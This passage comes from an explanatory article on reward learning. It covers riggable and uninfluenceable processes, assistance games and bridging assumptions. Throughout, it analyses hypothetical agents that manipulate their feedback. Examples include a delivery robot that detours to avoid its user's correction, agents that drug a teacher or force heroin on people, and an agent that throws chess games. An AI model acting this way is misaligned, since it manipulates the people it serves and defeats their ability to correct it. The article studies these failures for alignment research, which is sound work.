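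Under the theorem, a riggable process can be safe from wasting reward only because of the particular rewards involved. This is a weak guarantee when the process is meant to find out what the rewards should be. A riggable system may still avoid this failure in practice, since the harmful relabelling may look nothing like the rewards its designers have in mind.

Riggable processes would be difficult to avoid altogether, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it is running will be riggable. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and calls for research on how to measure and control rigging. One simple measure would be how far the agent can move the average. The leading question moves it by 0.4, and the child who is certain of both answers can move it all the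 way from one career to the other.

### Pointless questions and unasked ones

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated world of four squares by three. The agent starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The banker function gives 10 points for collecting the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each turn. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is an equal blend of the two.

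The agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a "counterfactual" agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her.

In one experiment, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The standard agent first walks to its mother and back, takes five turns in all, and scores 9.5. It could have predicted her answer, but the process doesn't make it a banker until she answers. Going straight north would have been better under both reward functions, so this is a small example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

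In the other experiment, both parents would say "doctor". If the standard agent asks a parent and acts on the answer, its quickest route is to visit its father and fetch the stethoscope, which scores 0.7. If it asks nobody, it keeps the blended function, which values the money at 5 points, so it goes straight to the money and gives itself a score of 4.9. Its true score is −0.1 by the doctor function, which both parents would have endorsed. The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

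In this second experiment, the standard agent rigs the process by staying silent, without asking a leading question or pressuring anyone. Adding the option not to ask makes the process riggable. In the one-round version of the example, where the child has to ask somebody, the same prior would make it unriggable because both parents would give the same answer.

Armstrong described this failure in 2015, using an agent that is undecided between baking one cake and causing three deaths. It knows that if it asks, its programmer will say that cake is right, and it will then earn 1 point for its cake. If it doesn't ask, each goal keeps a weight of one half and three deaths are worth 1.5 points, so it chooses not to ask.

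An agent can also rig the process after it has done the work. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can cook pizzas or wash away mud, and a lever that determines which task earns reward. The robot's best plan is to cook two pizzas, walk to the lever, set it to "cook" and stop. The walk produces nothing of value and only serves to make the earlier cooking count.

The gridworld agents found their strategies by trial and error, without anyone programming them to seek or avoid questions. But they had only 36 situations to explore (12 locations times three states of belief). The experiments confirm that these strategies are optimal for such agents, and give little indication of how readily a system in a more complicated setting would find them.

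### The robot that avoids correction

The reader who suggested the heroin example found it odd for an agent to plan around a change in its own goals. They asked whether the agent could choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. Such an agent would have no reason to seek a more convenient goal, but it would have a reason to protect its current one.

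Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher writing on the website Arbital, illustrates this with a delivery robot. The robot estimates a 60% chance that its user wants an item delivered to their home and a 40% chance that they want it at the office. It acts on the more likely possibility and heads for the home. One route passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going the wrong way, they can redirect it to the office. The robot will take a longer route to avoid being redirected.

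Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and the user always corrects the robot when it is wrong. The route past the restaurant then always leads to the right place. But the robot's current reward function gives 1 for the home and 0 for the office. Under that function, the restaurant route is worth only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance the user will send the robot to the office. Avoiding the user is worth 1, so the robot will accept any detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.4.

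Giving the robot a blend of the two functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The home is now worth 0.6 and the office 0.4. The restaurant route is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while going home without meeting the user is worth 0.6.

This process could be unriggable. If the user has a fixed wish and reports it honestly, the robot's average conclusion is 60% home and 40% office whichever route it takes. The fault is in the robot's planning, which uses its present goal to judge actions it will take after learning more.

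Christiano offers two solutions. The first is for the robot to learn what its user thinks of its conduct as well as where they want the item. If asked, the user would say that the robot shouldn't avoid them to escape correction. The second is to give the robot the fixed but indirect goal of doing whatever all the evidence, including future evidence, will show that the user wants. The restaurant route is then worth 1 and the detour at most 0.6, so the robot seeks out the user. Christiano doesn't consider the problem a serious obstacle to value learning.

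His second solution, however, has the agent judge its plans by the reward function it will have at the end, as the child and the heroin assistant do. This works for the delivery robot because the user's answer reveals a wish that is already settled. The heroin assistant can change the answer, so judging plans this way gives it a reason to do so. Evaluating plans by a future goal may therefore lead an agent to rig the process if the process allows it, although evaluating them by its present goal may lead it to avoid learning.

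### Whether behaviour can reveal rigging

It is hard to identify rigging from the outside, because an agent that rigs its reward function behaves exactly like one with a fixed goal. For each complete history, we can take the scores that the different reward functions give it and average them, weighting each by its probability after that history:

R*(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

This assigns one number to each history, so it is a single reward function that stays the same whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises this compound function will choose the same policies as one that maximises the score it expects from whichever function it ends up with. In the example with the penalty, the compound function gives 9 points if the mother says "banker" and 1 if the father says "doctor". Someone who watched the child go to its mother couldn't tell whether it was rigging its choice of career or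 had always wanted to hear her say "banker".

One objection to treating rigging as a defect is that some compound goals seem entirely reasonable. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, gives the example of an AI that knows an operation would help a patient but isn't allowed to operate without the patient's consent. Its compound goal is roughly that operating is good with consent and bad without it. The AI will therefore try to persuade the patient, just as another AI might try to persuade a human to say "death" because death is easier to provide than cake. Armstrong sees no reason why a goal like the medical one couldn't be a legitimate human preference. He notes that the underlying difficulty is defining acceptable persuasion and genuine consent.

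We can't solve this by banning compound goals, because ordinary preferences can have the same form. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. We could describe this as one preference that depends on hunger, or as two preferences that hunger switches between, and the behaviour would be the same.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that the compound function doesn't show whether the process behind it is riggable. They reply that they are judging the process, not the agent's behaviour or the reward function it effectively maximises. This answers the objection, but anyone looking for rigging must then know how the agent is supposed to use the feedback.

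In the medical case, the patient's "yes" gives permission, which makes the operation acceptable whether or not the patient already wanted it. Persuading the patient therefore need not corrupt any evidence, though it could be wrong for other reasons. The supervisor's "paper clips" is supposed to be evidence of what the supervisor already wanted, and a leading question makes that evidence less reliable. If designers used the patient's "yes" to find out what the patient had already wanted, the same persuasion would be rigging.

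Armstrong wrote the post in reply to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had been discussing assistance games, models in which a human and a machine maximise the same reward function but only the human knows it. Shah argued that because these games define a true reward function, the machine's best policy must conserve expected evidence about it and so can't involve rigging. Responding to the post, Shah agreed that a complicated enough reward function can make any behaviour optimal. He claimed only that the machine wouldn't rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, and accepted that a bad prior could cause harm in other ways.

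Armstrong conceded that he had misunderstood Shah, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things the machine can't influence. But he warned that a riggable process can also look like ordinary Bayesian learning. For example, a machine might start with a 50–50 prior on cake and death and update on what its programmer says. The only thing the machine can find out is what the programmer will say, and it can influence that.

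## Uninfluenceable processes: when the conclusion depends on facts outside the agent's control

Unriggability only restricts an average, so a process can satisfy it even when there is nothing for the agent to find out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, uninfluenceability, under which some fact about the environment determines the reward function and the agent's history matters only as evidence about that fact.

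### A rule from environments to rewards

In this formalism, an environment, μ, is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. It includes what the mother would say if the child asked her, even if the child never asks. The child's choices affect which of these facts the child discovers, but not what the facts are.

Suppose a rule, η, gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has to infer this from its history, so its probability for a reward function is

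P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over all the environments, and P(μ | h, ξ) is the probability of each one after the agent has updated its prior on its history. A reward acquisition process, ρ, is uninfluenceable if some rule η gives the same probabilities as ρ after every complete history.

The career example meets this condition if the parents always agree. Suppose there is an even chance that both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor". Let η assign the banker function to the first environment and the doctor function to the second. Asking either parent only reveals which environment the child is in. If the child hears "banker", it can rule out the second environment, so the formula gives the banker function probability 1. The child's own rule, to do what the parent says, gives the same result.

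Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Bayesian updating conserves expected evidence, so the agent's average later belief about its environment is the same under every policy. Since η turns beliefs about environments into beliefs about reward functions, the average reward function can't depend on the policy either.

Suppose the paper clip robot's goal is whatever its supervisor wanted before the robot spoke, and that a supervisor who wants pencils will still answer "paper clips" to the leading question four times in five. The robot hears "paper clips" nine times in ten, as before, but that answer now raises its confidence that the supervisor wants paper clips only from 50% to about 56%. It expects 5.3 points from the leading question and 6.5 from the neutral one. Asking the leading question instead of the neutral one used to raise its expected score by 2.8 points, but now lowers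 it by 1.2 because the leading question destroys information the robot needs.

An agent can choose how much to learn from an uninfluenceable process, and may learn nothing. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, a tossed coin determines the reward function, and the agent can't change how the coin landed. An AI that looks at the coin removes all its uncertainty about the reward function, while one that doesn't look stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

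### When the average holds and the outcome doesn't

The child's process is unriggable when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, but Armstrong and colleagues show that it is still influenceable. They assume that a suitable rule η exists and derive a contradiction:

1. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", two environments remain, and they are equally likely. In one, the father would also say "banker". In the other, he would say "doctor".
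2. The child is now certain of the banker function. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both of them do, so η must assign the banker function to both environments, including the one where the father would say "doctor".
3. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", two environments again remain. In one, the mother would also say "doctor". In the other, she would say "banker".
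4. The child is now certain of the doctor function, so by the same reasoning η must assign the doctor function to the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".
5. Steps 2 and 4 assign different functions to the same environment, so no such rule exists.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with treatment effects. A drug can have no effect on average because it helps half the patients and harms the other half. Unriggability is like requiring that the agent's decision have no average effect on its reward function, while uninfluenceability is like requiring that it have no effect in any case. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines its career. The average stays the same only because the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

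An agent can exploit this. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it normally gets 1 point if that side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two sides' reward functions but not the sides themselves. If it then plays white, it gets the point when white doesn't win.

The chance of ending up with the reward function for white is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win 60% of its games by trying, it expects 0.6 points without the swap and close to 1 with it, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose. Unriggability still guarantees that the agent won't sacrifice reward with certainty, but it doesn't ensure that the agent plays well.

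People can be manipulated in the same way. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes an AI that considers two goals equally likely and will adopt whichever one humans name. The AI could build a robot that rewires people at random to name one goal or the other. It could also build one that predicts what they are about to say and rewires them to say the opposite. Both plans leave each goal with a 50% chance of being named, but reversing the answers has this result only because the odds were even to begin with. If people had a 70% chance of naming the first goal, reversal would reduce it to 30%, and an unriggable process would rule out the plan. Random rewiring could still be allowed if the robot used the same 70–30 odds.

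*Uninfluenceable agents* explains that an agent may want a random goal because randomising can substitute for real learning that is slow or incomplete. If the supervisor is out until the afternoon, a robot that tosses a coin to choose its goal can start work in the morning. But the robot would have learned nothing about what it was meant to find out, just like the agent that rolled a die and believed what it then wrote down.

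### Making an unriggable process uninfluenceable

Despite these cases, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after each complete history. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of environments, but each observation is as likely as before. The agent's best policy depends only on these expectations and probabilities, so the agent will behave the same way in both processes.

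For the four equally likely pairs of answers, they give a rule that works without adding any environments. The last column of the table uses the earlier scores of 10 points for the banker function and 1 for the doctor function.

| Mother would say | Father would say | Reward function assigned by the rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 |
| Banker | Doctor | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
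| Doctor | Banker | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 3/2 doctor − 1/2 banker | −3.5 |

If the child hears "banker" from its mother, the first two rows remain. Their average is the banker function, which is worth (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10 points. If it hears "doctor" from its father, the second and fourth rows remain, and their average is the doctor function, worth 1 point. The contradiction disappears because the theorem preserves only the average reward function, so the child doesn't have to be certain of the banker function as long as the functions it considers possible average out to it.

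The chess case does need new environments. In one, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves its reward alone and tails if it makes the swap, and under the rule white should win. In the other, the coin lands the opposite way, and under the rule black should win. If the two environments are equally likely, the agent still sees heads half the time whatever it does and ends up with the same reward functions as before, but the process is now uninfluenceable. On this description, the agent discovers which side ought to win and the swap only changes which side it plays, but it still makes the swap and throws the game.

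It is implausible that a coin's fall would depend on an unrelated decision by the agent, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may need "impossible" environments. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about unriggable processes. It shows that we can redescribe the agent as learning a fact, but the new description doesn't improve the agent's behavior.

### Whether an invented fact can be learned

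*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* redescribes the career example with a ghost that has its own opinion about what the child should become. Whichever parent the child asks, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. A child that can ask only one question would hear "banker" and "doctor" equally often in the ghost's world and in the world of four equally likely pairs. In the ghost's world, however, the process is uninfluenceable, because the ghost already had its opinion before the child asked.

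On the factive definition, what someone has learned depends on what is true as well as on what they can tell, so the child can learn different amounts in the two worlds even though it can't tell them apart. If there is no ghost, a child that concludes "the ghost wants me to be a banker" has a false belief. The blended functions in the table are no better. The first row implies that the child should get extra points for failing as a doctor, which nobody in the family believes.

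The two worlds also differ once other evidence is available. Suppose the parents have separate opinions and the child reads in its mother's diary that she would say "banker". The child can now get 10 points for certain by asking her, or expect 5.5 by asking its father, so the process has become riggable. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, it learns what both parents will say, and its choice between them still makes no difference. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process is unstable, and that extra true information will usually make it riggable.

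This suggests a way to tell real facts from invented ones. A fact that the agent learns by asking a question should usually leave other traces, such as a diary, and these should indicate the same answer whatever the agent decides to ask. The fact behind the chess swap fails this test. If the agent could see how the coin landed before deciding whether to swap, it could choose which side to support.

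Strictly speaking, a process that included the possibility of finding the mother's diary would have been riggable from the start, because unriggability has to hold after every partial history. But designers rarely know everything an agent might come across. A process they proved unriggable could become riggable when the agent reads something they left out of the model.

### Two guards, one of whom lies

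A process can depend on a real fact and still be useless. The AI in the cake-or-death example tries to identify the honest guard before asking what people prefer. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this with asking one of the two guards at random and believing the answer.

Asking at random counts as learning, even though it seems careless. If the guard says "cake", either he is honest and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death. The AI has ruled out the other two combinations, so it knows something new about the world.

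The AI has no influence over the conclusion when a die it doesn't control picks the guard, because the result of the roll is then a fact about the environment. If the AI picked the guard itself, it could reverse the answer by asking the other one, since the two guards always contradict each other. If it also had no idea which guard was honest, the process would be unriggable but influenceable, like the chess case.

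The AI learns nothing about what people want from the guard's answer. If they want cake, the die is equally likely to pick the honest guard, who says "cake", or the liar, who says "death". If they want death, the two answers are again equally likely. The AI has learned a fact about the guard and people's preferences taken together, but that isn't what it was asked to learn.

The careful AI aims at the right fact, but it can rig its process by stopping its investigation early, because its reward function depends on when it decides to stop. *Learning and manipulating learning* proposes replacing the guard's eventual answer with what the honest guard would have said if the AI had asked him immediately. The AI can investigate for as long as it likes without changing that hypothetical answer.

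### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain this kind of repair by comparing instructions to a new agent. One is to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, because the agent can open the envelope but can't change what was put in it. Another is to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write that function itself.

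The third is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. This is again uninfluenceable. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

The same method works for any reward acquisition process. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, such as staying switched off or going straight to the mother. For each environment, we work out which histories this policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would draw from them:

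P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The sum runs over complete histories. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in it, so the result depends only on the environment.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the gridworld with the money and the stethoscope, using four equally likely pairs of answers. The standard agent visits its father because he is closer, then reaches its goal, taking three turns in all. It scores 9.7 as a banker or 0.7 as a doctor, averaging 5.2. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to go to the mother, has to walk further to learn her answer, so it takes five turns and averages 5.0.

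The standard agent appears to do slightly better because it scores itself by its father's answer. Measured by the mother's answer, it earns 9.7 or 0.7 points when the parents agree and loses 0.3 when they disagree, so its true average is 2.45. When the researchers made the parents always agree, both agents asked the father and averaged 5.2, because it no longer mattered whose answer counted.

Armstrong and colleagues made the mother the authority by choosing a default policy of visiting her, and the figure of 2.45 depends on that choice. If the default had been to visit the father, the standard agent would have been right every time. The counterfactual method prevents the agent from changing which parent's answer counts, but the designer still has to choose that parent.

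The method also makes it harder to correct the agent. Suppose its owner would have written "paper clips", but writes "pencils" after the agent truthfully reports that the office has run out of them. An agent following the third instruction will stick to paper clips if it can work out what the owner would otherwise have written. Staying switched off is also a poor default if the owner would leave the envelope empty without an agent to instruct. Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers of uninfluenceable processes must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

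They also describe an algebraic repair that makes a process unriggable without any counterfactuals. Whenever an action would shift the average reward function, the repair adds a correction that shifts it back. Suppose a robot makes paper clips by default, but could ask a supervisor who is equally likely to say "paper clips" or "pencils". If the robot asks, the correction adds half the paper clip reward function and subtracts half the pencil one. This preserves the average, but if the supervisor says "pencils", the robot values the two equally instead of preferring pencils.

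### Smiles and drugs

Koen Holtman, commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, objects that even an uninfluenceable process can encourage an agent to manipulate its teacher. He imagines an agent whose reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. The process assigns this function a probability of 1 after every history, so the agent can't change it. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. Holtman thinks this line of research is probably a dead end without further constraints.

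One reply is that the example shows a problem with the reward function's content, not with how the agent acquired it. A programmer could have written the same function by hand, and nobody would then blame the behaviour on a learning process. Armstrong and colleagues likewise set out to judge only the process.

The reply is correct, but it implies that uninfluenceability isn't sufficient for learning. An agent that is certain of its reward function from the start has nothing left to learn, yet its process is uninfluenceable. Learning also requires, at a minimum, that the reward function differ between environments the agent considers possible, and that the agent be able to get evidence about which one it is in.

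The line between content and acquisition is also easier to move than the reply suggests. Any riggable process has a compound reward function that leads to the same behaviour. If a designer replaced the process with one that always returns that compound function, the new process would be uninfluenceable, but the child would still go to its mother to hear her say "banker".

To block this move, we have to distinguish observations that are evidence about the goal from those the goal is about. In his comparison of the two formalisms, Armstrong notes that research on reward tampering does this by dividing observations into data, which inform the agent about its reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. A smile, in Holtman's example, is a state, while the supervisor's answer to the paper clip robot is data. The division reflects what the designers meant, but Armstrong adds that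 it makes no difference to the agent, which follows a fixed procedure for estimating its reward function.

A case from Carroll and colleagues is harder to dismiss as bad content. An AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material, and he returns to his former views whenever it stops. As a conspiracy theorist, Bob wants the system to keep showing him this material, even if he were to lose interest in it. Suppose the system takes its reward function from Bob's initial views. It can't change what those views were, so the process is uninfluenceable. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system learns his preferences correctly, and its best policy under them is to prevent him from changing.

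Holtman suggests that the missing constraints should separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a similar idea. Designers mark part of the world as delicate, and the agent counts only those effects of its actions on reward that don't pass through that part. In one example, a person is blocking a short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into a river and walks past. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way round.

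If we treated the teacher's state of mind as delicate, the agent would have no reason to drug the teacher, but it would also have no reason to tell them a joke, because every ordinary way of making someone smile works through their state of mind too. The constraint removes the harmful behaviour by leaving the agent with almost nothing to do, and the designers would still need a better reward function. The constraint works better when the reward concerns something outside the teacher's mind, such as paper clips. Even then, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* cautions that such methods depend on assumptions.

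*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead accepts that AI systems will change what people want, and proposes limiting both the total change in a person's preferences over a given period and the change at each step. It represents preferences as probabilities over actions or rankings, so designers can measure how much they change. The acceptable amount depends on the setting. For an educational system, designers might use a human tutor as the comparison. Such a limit could restrain a system that was turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It would be less effective against Holtman's drug, which could make the teacher smile without changing their preferences.

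## Misspecified feedback: whether an agent with a wrong model of people still learns

An uninfluenceable process makes the agent's reward function depend on facts that its actions don't change, but designers may specify that dependence wrongly. They may overestimate how reliable people's answers are or how consistently people act on their wishes.

### Assistance games

Assistance games are a good setting for this problem because they treat the true reward as a fixed unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human and the robot share a reward that depends on a parameter, θ, which is fixed before the first move and known only to the human. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human. Its goal is always to maximise the human's reward. If it notices that a person wants coffee in the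 morning, it learns more about how to achieve that goal, but it doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paper clip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paper clips. Working alone, the human would make two paper clips. A robot that saw this would conclude that θ was above 0.5, guess about 0.75, and make 90 paper clips, which are worth 46.8 points. The human does better overall by making one of each. These are worth 0.04 points less than two paper clips, but a robot that understands the signal will then make 50 of each, which are worth 50 points.

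The signal works only if the robot knows which policy the human is following. Under the best joint plan, the human makes two paper clips only when θ is above about 0.55. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot expects this plan, but the human makes what they like best. The robot will see two paper clips and rule out the true value, even though it has followed Bayes' rule correctly and neither of them has manipulated the other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it observes.

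### Whether the robot could force an answer

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that assistance games don't remove the incentive to manipulate. A robot that models people as perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate what they say, could force the human to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought giving the robot several models of human error wouldn't help, because it would also steer its choice between the models.

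Paul Christiano replied that a Bayesian robot has no reason to do this if it treats people's preferences as settled before its first action. He imagined a robot that assumes anyone who claims to like death really does, and that could easily make someone claim it. The robot would take the claim as evidence only if it were unaware of its influence on the claim, and then it wouldn't go out of its way to use that influence. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". The behavior could arise only if designers wrote the updating rule directly, without deriving it from a model of people, or if they let the agent's actions cause the preferences. He didn't expect designers to do either, though the child who adopts whatever career its parent names follows a rule of the first kind.

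Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, supported Christiano with a numerical example. A robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 points if they like it and −5 if they don't. The robot also believes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. The expected value of giving heroin is therefore 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1 point. Whatever the robot does, it expects to hear "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

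A "yes" would raise the robot's belief that the person likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, and a "no" would lower it to about 14%. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 40%. Giving the drug loses the robot a point and brings no extra information, so the robot doesn't give it. If it can ask first and act only on a "yes", its expected gain is one point.

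Taylor's robot behaves well partly because it is mistaken about people. It doesn't know that someone who has just had heroin may well ask for more, whatever they thought of it before. Armstrong was concerned about a robot that does know this. He compared the heroin case to threatening a person with a gun and asking them to report that they are happy. A robot with a sensible model of people would treat the report as a lie, but one that assumed people are always rational would conclude that the person likes being threatened in this way.

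### Estimators and controllers

The argument resumed in 2020, when Armstrong published *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* In the comments, Rohin Shah described a design that would behave as Armstrong feared. An estimator updates its beliefs about the human's reward function by a fixed rule. A controller chooses actions using an accurate model of human behavior, and receives whatever reward the estimator calculates at the end. With Taylor's numbers, the controller can predict that a dose always produces a "yes", which moves the estimator from 40% to 73%. It gives heroin because the expected reward is 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 ≈ 2.3 points.

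Shah objected that nobody had proposed building assistance robots this way. A single system that solves the whole game has no uninformed part to exploit, so it would not set out to produce a misleading answer. It could still go wrong, for instance by giving someone heroin to see whether they like it, hearing "yes" and continuing.

Armstrong replied, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, that the harm can occur even if no part of a system tricks another. Suppose the whole system correctly predicts that people will refuse heroin if asked first but want more if given some first, and assumes that people know what they want. A reward function that fits all of this makes heroin good for people who have been forced to take it and bad for people who were free to refuse. The system will then force heroin on people, and all its parts will rate this as the right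 action.

The table applies Taylor's numbers to each kind of agent. The last column shows what the agent expects, before acting, to gain by giving heroin.

| What the agent assumes | Belief that the person likes heroin, after a dose and a "yes" | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are 80% reliable, with or without a dose | 73% | −1 |
| The controller knows that a dose always produces "yes", but the estimator treats answers as 80% reliable | 73% | 2.3 |
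| A dose always produces "yes", so the answer is not evidence | 40% | −1 |
| A dose always produces "yes", and people are always right about what they want | 100% | 5 |

Only the agent with a separate estimator is rigging its learning process, because it can raise the estimator's belief from 40% to 73% at will, which violates conservation of expected evidence. The agent in the last row is already certain that people like heroin once they have had it, so its belief doesn't change. Its process is unriggable and uninfluenceable, yet it expects to gain the most from giving heroin.

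Shah and Armstrong agreed that an assistance game rules out rigging relative to its own prior. However, it offers no protection if the prior or the updating rule is wrong. Shah accepted that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* identifies another problem for the agent in the last row. People's behaviour shows how they rank their options after a forced dose and how they rank them without one, but not how they compare the two situations. Adding 100 points to everything that follows a forced dose, or subtracting 100, would not change how people behave in either situation, so whether the agent uses force depends on its prior. The human could settle the matter by objecting in advance, but only if they knew what the agent might do and had a way to express a view on it.

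### Bridging assumptions

In these examples, what the agent learns depends on what it takes a "yes" to show. Armstrong calls this kind of premise a bridging assumption, because it connects what people do or say to what they prefer. If someone orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and returns with friends, they probably like it. The same behaviour shows very little if the restaurant belongs to a mobster they owe money to, and less than usual, for a different reason, if it belongs to their child.

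*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* compares three bridging assumptions for an assistance game. The first is that the human knows their true reward function and acts on it rationally, apart from random slips. The second differs only in that the human has a noisy impression of their reward function. Armstrong rejects both as false and expects either to produce bad results from almost any prior. The third is that the human is biased and has an imperfect impression of their reward function. He accepts this as true, but it is too vague to use until a designer specifies the biases and imperfections. The designer would also have to define who counts as the human, since the agent could otherwise operate on someone's brain and consult the result.

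Armstrong concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. The agent needs a joint prior, which gives a probability to each combination of preferences and behaviour. Christiano had made a similar point in 2016, saying that it is very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences and that he doubted anyone could do it. He expected a bad specification to lead to poor performance, while Armstrong expected it to lead to something that looked like manipulation.

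### Falsehoods, wrong variables and no information

An agent with a wrong bridging assumption may learn a falsehood, learn a different variable from the one its designers intended, or learn nothing.

An agent learns a falsehood when it draws the wrong conclusion from informative feedback. Suppose an engineer has swapped "paper clips" and "pencils" in the paper clip robot's dictionary. The robot concludes that its supervisor wants pencils whenever they want paper clips, and vice versa. On the factive definition, it has learned nothing about the supervisor's wishes, since all its conclusions about them are false. But its records still contain the truth, and an engineer who corrects the dictionary can recover it without asking the supervisor again.

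An agent can reach accurate conclusions about a different variable from the one it was meant to learn. If the supervisor only reads out orders from head office, the robot will become a good judge of what head office wants. Correcting how the robot interprets the supervisor's words won't help, because it needs different evidence. Armstrong gives the more extreme example of a system that treats the hypothalamus as the human and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. Such a model might fit human behaviour very well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but needn't be the person's own.

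In many real cases, a learned reward only partly reflects how acceptable an output is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents such a reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the output's actual acceptability, s is an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour, and α is the weight on q. Suppose α is 0.6. An answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.52, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.70. The agent has learned something about acceptability, but it picks the less acceptable answer when it maximises this reward.

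An agent learns nothing about what people want from feedback that would have been the same whatever they wanted. One example is the "yes" that a person always gives after a dose of heroin. Someone who discovers the problem later can stop the agent from relying on that answer, but can't infer the person's preference from it.

We can partly separate these failures by measuring information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the mutual information between the true reward function and the one the agent maximises, which is the number of bits each provides about the other. It is zero when the agent has learned nothing, and can't exceed the length of the message the agent built its reward function from. A single answer of "paper clips" or "pencils" therefore provides at most one bit. The robot with the swapped dictionary still gets that bit,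 so information is necessary but not sufficient for learning the intended goal.

A little information about the true reward function may not make an agent safe either. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting at random unless its reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about the true one. They assume that the agent knows its environment exactly and maximises a fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes, so the result doesn't cover an agent that remains uncertain about its goal and keeps learning.

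The formal tests from earlier sections don't detect any of these failures. A Bayesian agent conserves expected evidence under its own probabilities, even when they are wrong. Someone with a better model of people could predict which way the agent's beliefs would move, much as the reader of the forecaster's manual could predict the morning forecast.

### Preferences and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why an agent can't work out both its bridging assumption and a person's preferences from observed behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

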